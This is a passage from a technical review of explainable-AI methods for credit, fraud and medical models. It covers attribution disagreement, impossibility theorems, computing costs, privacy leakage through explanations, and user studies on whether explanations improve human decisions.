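| $9,000 | 37% | 42.5% |
| $10,000 (applicant) | 40% | 40% |
| $11,000 | 43% | 37.5% |

The Shapley value of debt is 30 points under both models, because it measures the effect of raising debt from $0 to $10,000. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes around $10,000, which is 3 points per $1,000 under model A and −2.5 under model B. So under model B the Shapley value is positive and the gradient is negative, and both are correct. The two explanations of the bankruptcy could have differed in the same way, although the interviewee concluded that only one deserved trust.

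According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, disagreement between methods is informative only when they use the same baseline and the same way of altering inputs and filling in absent features. A developer should therefore check that both methods explain the same output, divide it among the same features and make the same comparison before concluding that either is unstable. In line with this account, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, but not with Integrated Gradients.

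Correlated features create a problem that no choice of method can remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when several equally good models use correlated features differently. A faithful ranking puts debt first for the model that relies on debt, and credit cards first for the model that relies on cards. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete one has to put either debt or cards first. The developer therefore has to drop at least one requirement, and could drop completeness, for example, by reporting the two features as tied.

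### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Models A and B would give the applicant the same explanation, "debt added 30 points", so nobody can tell from it which model the bank has. But what the applicant should do depends on the model. Paying off $2,000 would lower the estimate to 34% under model A, and the bank would grant the loan, but it would raise the estimate to 45% under model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap they explain, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a moderately rich set of possible models, which neural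 networks easily provide. In the example, the set is rich enough because it includes a model that bends near $10,000 without changing the total.

Under these conditions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves near an input. This applies to questions about recourse, such as the applicant's, and about whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

The theorem limits what attributions can guarantee when the person knows little else about the model, but it does not imply that they always mislead. If the bank had built its model so that more debt could never lower the estimated risk, model B would be impossible, and the applicant would know that paying off debt could not raise the estimate. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, because they need not add up to the gap. A gradient would correctly describe the effect of paying off a small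 amount of debt, but not of paying off all of it.

The most useful alternative is to run the model on the inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the question is precisely defined, running the model repeatedly can work better than complex attribution methods. To find out whether paying off $2,000 would help, the bank only needs to enter the remaining debt of $8,000 and read the result. The same approach works for a question about every small change to twenty features, but it takes many more runs.

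### Rough tools in the hands of developers

An unreliable method can still be useful to someone who treats its results as something to investigate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes this view, describing explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. *XALIGN* (2026) uses disagreement between methods as a warning. When TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME conflict, features may be interacting or there may be too little data, so an analyst should look more closely before acting on the prediction.

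Testing the faults that attributions suggest can be worthwhile even if most of them are not real. Suppose attributions suggest ten possible faults, only one of which is real, and each takes an hour to test. The developer finds the real fault within ten hours, which may be time well spent if the model would otherwise be released with it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, three quarters of the developers who responded reported such benefits.

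This defence works only if developers run the tests. In the same survey, only 38.2% of respondents had used sanity checks on their explanations, and 35.3% had used quantitative measures. About a quarter had not known which method to choose, and a similar share had been unsure how to set a method's parameters. Citing Kaur and colleagues' study, Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 had a useful clue but did not investigate it.

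Agreement between methods can't replace a test either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that developers can control how much the models' explanations disagree. That might reduce confusion, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients already agree perfectly about model B. Both give debt 30 points, and neither shows that paying off $2,000 would make things worse.

### Why end users are worse placed

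A refused applicant usually receives one explanation and cannot rerun LIME to see whether the number changes, compare the result with SHAP's, or enter a lower debt into the bank's model. A developer who follows a false lead may waste an hour, but under model B an applicant could waste $2,000 and the months it took to save it. A loan officer sees many cases and might notice an odd explanation, but usually can't query the model freely either.

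Applicants also have less training than the people in these studies. Few participants with machine learning experience could say what a SHAP plot's axis meant, so a bank should not expect applicants to. Turning the plot into prose would make it easier to read but no more reliable. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* examines credit explanations that a language model writes from only the four most important features, although it takes eight to account for 80% of the total attribution. An applicant who reads a fluent explanation of four features cannot tell that another method would have ranked home ownership first.

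Because the methods disagree, organisations can also choose the explanation that suits them. A lender, for example, could try several methods and report the one that makes a refusal look most reasonable, without stating anything false. Patel also cites research showing that a model's owner can make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs that may not resemble real people, and the owner can make the model behave differently on those inputs.

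An honest organisation can do some of the developer's checks for the reader. Before telling an applicant that debt counted against them, the bank can generate the explanation again, try another reasonable baseline and run the model with several lower amounts of debt. If the results support the claim, the bank can also report what it found, such as "with $2,000 less debt, your estimated risk would be 34%". That statement is correct under model A, and the bank would catch the error under model B. The applicant can understand it without knowing what a Shapley value is.

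## Can explanations be computed fast enough and shared without leaking data?

A bank that checks an explanation before sending it has to run its model many more times, and everything it sends reveals a little more about the model and the data behind it. Organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that computing time and privacy were among their reasons for keeping explanations from end users. The paper's conclusion lists latency, the delay between asking for an explanation and receiving it, as a limit on explanations in general. But computing time differs so much between methods that the claim needs to be tested separately for attributions, counterfactuals and influential training examples.

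### Attributions for tabular data

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every coalition of features. Thirty features have 2³⁰ coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. If each coalition needs one model call and each call takes 10 microseconds, explaining the prediction for one applicant takes three hours. Filling in the absent features from 100 background rows takes 100 times as long, about 12 days.

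Sampling reduces this. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP makes 200,000 calls, which take two seconds. That is fast enough to explain a loan refusal, but not a card payment that a bank must accept or block within milliseconds. A company that explained a million payments a day this way would need 23 days of computing for each day of payments. Sampling also adds random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many samples.

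TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models built from decision trees. A tree sends each case through a series of questions, such as whether debt exceeds $8,000, to a leaf that holds an output value. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. In a tree six questions deep, each path involves at most six features, no matter how many features the bank records. As TreeSHAP moves down the tree, it keeps a running total for each size of coalition of these features instead of going through the coalitions one at a time. These totals are enough because the Shapley formula gives coalitions of the same size the same weight.

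According to Lundberg and colleagues, the running time of their method grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. The earlier exact method took time proportional to TLM2ᴹ for M features. With 100 trees of 64 leaves, a depth of six and 30 features, their method takes about 230,000 steps and the earlier one about 200 trillion.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) timed TreeSHAP on 12 models of widely varying size, all built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree models. On an ordinary processor, TreeSHAP took 0.003 to 51.8 seconds to explain 1,000 rows, so the slowest model took about 52 milliseconds per row. The paper's own method took 0.002 to 7.7 seconds. It calculates a feature's expected contribution when every other feature is present with probability p, then averages the result over all values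 of p from 0 to 1. In the loan example, late payments add 20 points without debt and 40 with it, so the expected contribution is 20 + 20p and the average is 30, the Shapley value. For tree models, eight values of p gave results as precise as the output format could record. XGBoost's maintainers have merged the code, so developers will get the faster version when they update the package.

Both methods fill in absent features based on how the training data split at each question in the tree. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that two trees can therefore get different explanations even if they give the same output for every input. A bank that wants to compare an applicant with a particular group, such as people who got loans, needs to use background rows from that group instead. Explanations that use background rows used to be much slower to compute, because the work grew with the number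 of predictions explained multiplied by the number of background rows.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) removed most of that work. For any one leaf at depth six, a background row matters only through its six yes-or-no answers along the path, so millions of rows reduce to counts of at most 64 patterns. On network-intrusion data, the method explained 3 million rows against 4.9 million background rows in 162 seconds, or 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and the paper estimates that the algorithm in the SHAP package would have taken eight years. In practice, the package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background set. If a developer's file is sorted by branch, all 100 could come from the same branch, which would change the explanations without making them look wrong.

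The new method slows down on deep trees because the number of pattern combinations it handles can triple with each added level, from 729 at depth six to 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reports a version that is 33 times as fast as the previous best at depth 12 and 162 times as fast at depth 15. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) saves time by doing part of the calculation before any applicant arrives, but the storage it needs per leaf doubles with each added level. A tree with 600 leaves and a depth of 16 would require storing about 39 million numbers.

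Models that aren't made of trees need a different shortcut. One is an amortised explainer, a neural network trained to output attributions directly. A well-known example is FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021. KernelSHAP has to fit a new linear model for each applicant, whereas a trained amortised explainer can explain a new applicant in a single pass through the network.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used this approach to meet the millisecond limits of fraud detection, and checked it against KernelSHAP run with many samples. On the Shapley variant where it did best, the two agreed on the top feature about 90% of the time. That may be good enough for a developer looking for patterns, but if a bank told applicants only the main reason for a refusal, about one in ten would get a different reason than KernelSHAP would give. The bank could not catch these errors by checking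 that the attributions add up, because the method forces them to. The bank would also have to retrain the explainer whenever it changed the model.

Latency is no longer a good reason to withhold attributions for tabular data, and for tree models it was already a weak reason in 2019, when TreeSHAP was available. Latency is still a problem for large neural networks. If one model call takes a tenth of a second, KernelSHAP's 200,000 calls take more than five hours. Integrated Gradients is much faster for these networks because it needs at most a few hundred gradients.

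### Counterfactual searches

A counterfactual search starts again for each person, and the time it takes depends mainly on how many features it changes at once. Suppose a lender uses 30 features and tries ten alternative values for each. There are 300 ways to change one feature, 43,500 ways to change two and about 4 million ways to change three. At 10 microseconds per model call, checking every change to one or two features takes less than half a second. Adding changes to three features raises the total to about 41 seconds. The search can stop there because advice involving more than three changes would be hard to follow.

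Better search methods check far fewer candidates. Organisation C, which looks for corrections to Medicare forms, sped up a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines promising candidates. Such methods can miss the smallest change that would work, so an applicant might repay $3,000 when $2,000 would have been enough. The bank can still confirm with one model call that $3,000 works. When only one feature changes, such as debt, the bank can try repayments in steps of $500.

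These times are too short to explain why applicants rarely receive counterfactuals, since a bank can run the search before it sends the refusal letter. The harder problem that Bhatt and colleagues describe is finding changes that are possible in the real world. Faster computation wouldn't help a lender learn whether an applicant would have to change jobs to get a raise.

Computing time matters more when a lender takes causes into account. If the lender tests each candidate under 100 possible sets of causal equations, to guard against choosing the wrong one, the 41-second search takes more than an hour. That would be fast enough for a letter, but too slow for a website where applicants try out different options.

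### Influential training examples

Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the model. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry. For a simple insurance model with 100 parameters, it has only 10,000 entries, and a computer could rank 100,000 past drivers by influence almost instantly. Delays like Organisation F's are therefore a problem for larger models.

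Large models also have large gradients. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient for one training example takes up 28 gigabytes. Developers therefore compress the gradients, store them once and compare each new query with the stored versions. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) found that loading the stored gradients took 96% of the query time in one such method, LoGRA. The paper's own method, also called LoRIF, approximates each grid of numbers in the compressed gradients by multiplying one column by one row. A grid of 100 by 100 then takes 200 numbers to store instead of 10,000.

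For 1,000 queries to a language model with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF cut the time from 782 seconds to 36 and the storage from 1,639 gigabytes to 81. To measure quality, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and checked how much more likely the queried text became. The increase was 0.50% for LoRIF and 0.55% for LoGRA, a difference within the margin of error. A larger version of LoRIF took 470 seconds and reached 0.99%.

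These times are for a batch of queries. Answering a single query would take much longer than a thousandth of 36 seconds, because the computer would still have to go through the whole store. Building the store also requires computing a gradient for every training example. Li and colleagues did this for fine-tuning data and have not yet tested the method on the much larger datasets used in pretraining.

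Fast methods can also be inaccurate. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared four methods' predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which calculates how each example's weight affects the outcome of the entire training run, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those results. The other three had correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. TrackStar, which compresses its gradients and is one of the methods best suited to answering many queries, had the lowest.

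*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and time. The researchers trained models on 512 short sequences, then retrained them with one sequence left out at a time. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the effects of removing sequences, and its time to answer 64 queries on one high-end graphics processor. AdamW-influence is the formula Deng and colleagues corrected for a common training method. Its reduced versions use ten random samples of the numbers in each layer's gradient.

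| Method | GPT-2, correlation | GPT-2, time | 7-billion model, correlation | 7-billion model, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, samples of 512 | 0.68 | 10 s | 0.44 | 73 s |
| AdamW-influence, samples of 8,192 | 0.76 | 28 s | 0.63 | 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 | 1,137 s | out of memory | – |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | 1,265 s | out of memory | – |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 34 s | 0.37 | 368 s |

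On GPT-2, using the smallest samples cut the time to get an answer from 19 minutes to 10 seconds but lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.68. The two most accurate methods could not run on the larger model. OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo training text, whereas 512 sequences contain only about 65,000 tokens.

Amortisation works here too. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small network to predict gradient-based rankings from the text alone. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, the network took 126 seconds plus 247 seconds of setup, while LESS, which computes the gradients, took 4,801 seconds. Their ranking quality scores were close, at 0.65 and 0.66. However, the network did much worse on kinds of data it had not seen in training, so it is a risky way to trace unexpected outputs.

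The 2019 claim about latency still holds for large language models. A developer can wait minutes or hours to find out which examples shaped an output, but a user in the middle of a conversation cannot. OLMoTrace responds in seconds only because it matches words instead of estimating influence. The faster methods of estimating influence, even if they were instant, would be too unreliable to justify telling a user that a particular document was responsible. Explanations for small models can be computed fast enough, but the influential examples may be other customers' records.

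### What explanations reveal about the model

Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 30 features plus a constant. Someone who sees only scores needs 31 well-chosen queries to work out the formula, but someone who also receives the gradient needs one, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradients can also be used to reconstruct neural networks, with far fewer queries than predictions alone would require.

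Counterfactuals can reveal a model too, because the nearest one usually lies at the cut-off. The lender described earlier approved loans when salary plus five times savings reached $225,000. Its refused applicant could get the loan with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000, or with $75,000 and $30,000. If the applicant knows that the rule is a weighted sum, these two points are enough to recover it. An extra $5,000 in savings makes up for $25,000 less in salary, so savings count five times as much as salary, and either point then gives the cut-off.

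This kind of leak mainly hurts the company, because competitors could copy its model. Applicants may benefit from knowing the rule, since it helps them plan and makes unfair treatment easier to spot. Protecting a trade secret is a weaker reason for a bank to withhold an explanation than protecting its customers. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where criminals could use the rule to avoid being caught and other customers would bear some of the losses.

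A company can reduce leaks by limiting how many explanations each person receives, or by rounding or leaving out exact numbers. Rounding a recommended repayment up from $2,000 to $2,500 hides the exact cut-off, but the applicant could end up repaying $500 more than necessary. Limiting explanations does little to protect a very simple model, as the salary example shows, but it makes a complex one harder to copy and still gives an ordinary applicant an answer.

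### What explanations reveal about other people

*Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies membership inference, in which someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. A model often fits its training records unusually closely, so its output may behave differently around them than around new records. Gradient-based explanations describe that behaviour and can therefore reveal membership, which may itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained its model only on diabetic patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour was in the data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

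Showing real training examples exposes people much more directly. Influence functions tend to pick out outliers, who are often the easiest people to recognise. In the ten-driver example, every customer would see the record of the driver who claimed 1,100. Removing the name may not help if the driver has an unusual car or lives in a small town. Counterfactuals can cause the same problem when a method returns the nearest training example with the other outcome. The advice given to a refused applicant could then contain a successful customer's income and debts.

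An insurer can avoid much of this by reporting averages, such as the average premium for the 200 drivers most similar to the customer. A developer who already has permission to see the training records can still inspect individual examples. The gradient stores that Li et al. and Quirke et al. describe also need protection, because each entry comes from one training example.

Differential privacy guarantees that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. It does this by adding random noise. Suppose the insurer caps claims at 1,100 and publishes the mean for its ten drivers. Replacing one record could move the mean by up to 110. With ε set to 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 110, more than half of the true mean of 200. For 100,000 drivers, the same guarantee requires noise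 of about 0.01.

The loss of accuracy therefore falls mostly on small datasets and small groups. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, the model's predictions for children depended on four children, and strong protection would prevent the model from learning much from them. It would also make explanations based on influential examples less informative, because the method limits how much any one record can affect the model. Training a neural network this way usually loses more accuracy than publishing one average, since the noise affects many parameters over many steps.

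If a bank adds noise to each explanation separately, the privacy guarantee weakens with every explanation it releases. Training the model once with differential privacy avoids this, because any explanation that uses only that model and the applicant's own file reveals nothing further about the training records. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Harder, Bauer and Park that trains such a model to produce its own local and global explanations. The guarantee does not cover explanations that use the original data, such as influential examples, nearest training examples or Shapley values with real customers as background rows. It also does not keep the model secret, because an applicant can still work out the lender's rule from two counterfactuals.

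## Do explanations help people who decide with a model's advice?

Once a bank can compute explanations quickly and share them safely, it can show its loan officers an explanation next to each score. This is worthwhile if the officers make better decisions than they would with the score alone.

### The right comparison

To test whether explanations help, researchers need to measure how well people decide alone, with a model's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. Only the difference between the last two shows the explanation's effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants first chose an answer alone, then could change it after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation.

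| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction produced the whole gain of almost 12 points between the first and last columns, so an experiment that compared only those two would wrongly attribute the gain to the explanation. The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. The researchers had told participants that the model was right about 76% of the time, and participants would have done much better by copying it than they did by using their own judgement.

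The model's accuracy on its own is therefore a useful fourth figure. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help, and found that the model alone would usually have done better than the people it advised. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% of the time with an explained model, but the model alone reached 87.0%. In such a study, an explanation can raise accuracy just by leading people to agree with the model.

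Overall accuracy can also hide overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer gets a model's advice on 100 applications, and the advice is right for 80.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Prediction and explanation | 76 | 6 | 82 |

With the explanation, the officer is as accurate as before but follows 14 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10. The bank would lose money from this if following wrong advice tends to be expensive, for example because it leads to large loans that nobody repays.

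Overreliance is harder to define when the outcome depends partly on chance. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two loan applicants with identical files and the same prediction. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who follows the advice in both cases has relied on it properly once and wrongly once, although the officer had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by whether people follow the model when they should expect it to do better than they would. This is fairer to the officer, but it requires researchers to have a good estimate of how accurate the person and the model would each be.

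### Two early experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The experiments tested the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends, not an explanation added afterwards.

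Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than other participants on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not, both in the first experiment and in a second one with prices closer to the US average.

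The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. When participants had to estimate every price before they knew there would be a model, those who then saw the weights corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A loan officer who studies a chart of attributions might likewise miss something strange in the applicant's file. A bank could reduce that risk by asking for the officer's own judgement before showing the model's.

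Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do very well just by copying it. Every group that got the model's advice also saw how confident the model was, so the study tested whether explanations helped beyond that.

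On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the model was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's predictions and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights of the most influential words reached 88%. In the other two tasks, explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores either, even when one of the researchers wrote them by hand. Ribeiro, who had introduced LIME, was a co-author, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

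The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the predicted answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. The researchers also highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. Participants then agreed less with its uncertain predictions but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because people can know that advice may be wrong without knowing the right answer.

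### Shapley values in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight Shapley variants on people as well as on mathematical measures. Their 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about cases from five datasets on card fraud, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and maternal health. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, though 25 already knew about Shapley values. Participants saw the model's score for each case and could look up the raw data. Except in control cases, they also saw an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

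The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a figure above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than for the average explanation.

| Shapley variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
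| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

If people make 80% of decisions correctly without an explanation, an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower their accuracy to about 75%, and one of 1.19 would raise it to about 83%. None of the eight odds ratios for accuracy differs from 1 by more than chance could explain. But the estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible. With the same 80% starting accuracy, the data for the joint-marginal variant are compatible with an accuracy of about 76% to 87%. No variant reliably saved time either, and a typical decision took about 16% longer with the zero baseline.

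Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline variants and hardly at all with the uniform one, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a good reason to worry about this, but it isn't direct evidence of overreliance, because they did not measure how often people followed wrong scores with and without an explanation.

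None of the measures that researchers usually use to rate explanations was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident with explanations that concentrate on a few features, even though these are supposed to be easier to understand. People tended to find the filtered conditional variant, the most concentrated of the eight, confusing. A company that uses these measures to choose an explanation for its analysts could therefore choose a bad one.

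Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software and would gain from showing that explanations help analysts. Their failure to find a benefit is therefore more convincing than a positive result would have been.

### Doctors and security analysts

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Across the review, attributions such as heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinion of a system than their decisions. Several studies had better results with explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts. These findings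 are tentative because the reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile. They count any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

Positive results need the same scrutiny. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found the improvement described in its title, but participants received only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it will raise their accuracy, including a confident but empty explanation. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) is a harder test because it gave lay readers of radiology reports both right and wrong predictions. Their final answers were more often correct when they had explanations.

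In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) added SHAP and LIME to a tool for cybersecurity analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A model predicted whether a file of Python code used machine learning, and the tool highlighted the words that counted for or against the prediction. Sometimes SHAP marked a word as strong evidence for the prediction while LIME marked it as strong evidence against. The researchers had hoped that two methods would be more robust than one, but the conflicts confused users. Some analysts also expected the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes.

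These are impressions from demonstrations, not measurements of accuracy. In one success, a user asked whether the model should be relying on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python code. That is an excellent question for the model's developers, but it doesn't help the analyst judge whether the prediction about this particular file is right.

Other studies have measured trust instead of decisions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) covers 20 papers on explanations. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly in complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations increased mental effort, slowed people down or didn't change their trust. Greater trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too little.

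### When checking is cheap

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain from a correct answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have little reason to use it.

Researchers tested this by having 731 people solve a series of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, which was close to people's own accuracy. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

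In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, it reduced overreliance and improved people's accuracy. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did not help in mazes of any size, because following them took so much effort. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants followed wrong advice. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

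These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers had designed them to expose every error. An attribution for a loan has nothing like the wall to reveal a mistake. Someone who will repay and someone who will default can have the same attribution, and then a loan officer can't tell from the chart which is which.

Fok and Weld generalize this idea, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, because it may be very negative.

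To support the account, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the model's advice and whether people with the model did better than either alone. The team did better in all five comparisons with verifiable explanations. It did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it might have done better even without the explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results. Doing better than both is also a demanding standard, since an explanation can improve people's decisions without making them more accurate than the model.

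Faithfulness matters less on this view. If a model guesses the answer to a maths problem and then writes a valid proof, the proof does not describe how the model got its answer, but the reader can still check it. A faithful list of a thousand weights does not help someone with one decision to make. This helps explain why developers, who want to know what the model relies on, get more from attributions than loan officers, who want to know whether a particular applicant will repay.

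### Does the account fit the failures?

Explanations often show how a model reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right. The weights in the apartment experiments showed how the model had reached a price, but participants had to look at the layout to see that the price was wrong. A fraud analyst can see from a Shapley chart why a payment scored highly, but not whether the cardholder made it. Fok and Weld add that explanations seldom look absurd when the model is wrong, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A correct prediction can also come with an odd explanation, and someone who rejects the prediction for that reason makes a new mistake.

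An attribution can still help a loan officer partly verify a model's advice by showing which records to check. The officer might find, for example, that some late payments belong to another customer. This would catch an error in the input, but not an error in how the model weighs correct inputs. The benefit would also depend on how many files contain input errors, which laboratory studies with clean data don't measure.

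The LSAT questions are the hardest case for the account to explain. Written arguments for answers to logic questions look easy to verify, yet they did not help Bansal and colleagues' participants. Fok and Weld classify these arguments as unverifiable. If the only evidence for that classification is that the arguments failed to help, no result could disprove the account. It needs an independent measure of how easily people can check an explanation, such as how long they take to find a planted error. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to this by predicting which mazes and explanations would make a difference, although their prediction about medium mazes failed.

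### Does plain text solve the problem?

Cohen and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but with advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5. They gave 80 people ten questions each, chosen so that the advice was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 saw only the predicted answer. The others also saw an explanation written by the language model, an expert's explanation taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, or the model's probability for each option.

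| Participants saw | Accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

This is the strongest evidence here that written explanations can improve decisions. People who saw the language model's explanations were much more accurate than the other groups, and more accurate than the advice itself, which was right 60% of the time. They followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, so they were not just agreeing more often. They still failed to correct over half of the errors. The groups were small, and people who saw only the prediction rejected so much good advice that there was plenty of room for improvement. The paper also reports identical test statistics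 for accuracy and error correction, probably because one set was copied by mistake.

Written explanations did not help with the visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 100 people, accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in every group that had a model's help, whether or not the group also saw a language model's explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. People with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. A written explanation is harder to check against a pattern of shapes than against a passage of text, just as a path through a maze was harder to follow in words than as a line.

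Combining text with images has mixed effects. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research which found that a wrong text and a wrong image together can doubly mislead people, but that people question the model more when the two conflict. Such conflicts confused the cybersecurity analysts, but the confusion may have had some value if it prompted them to read the code.

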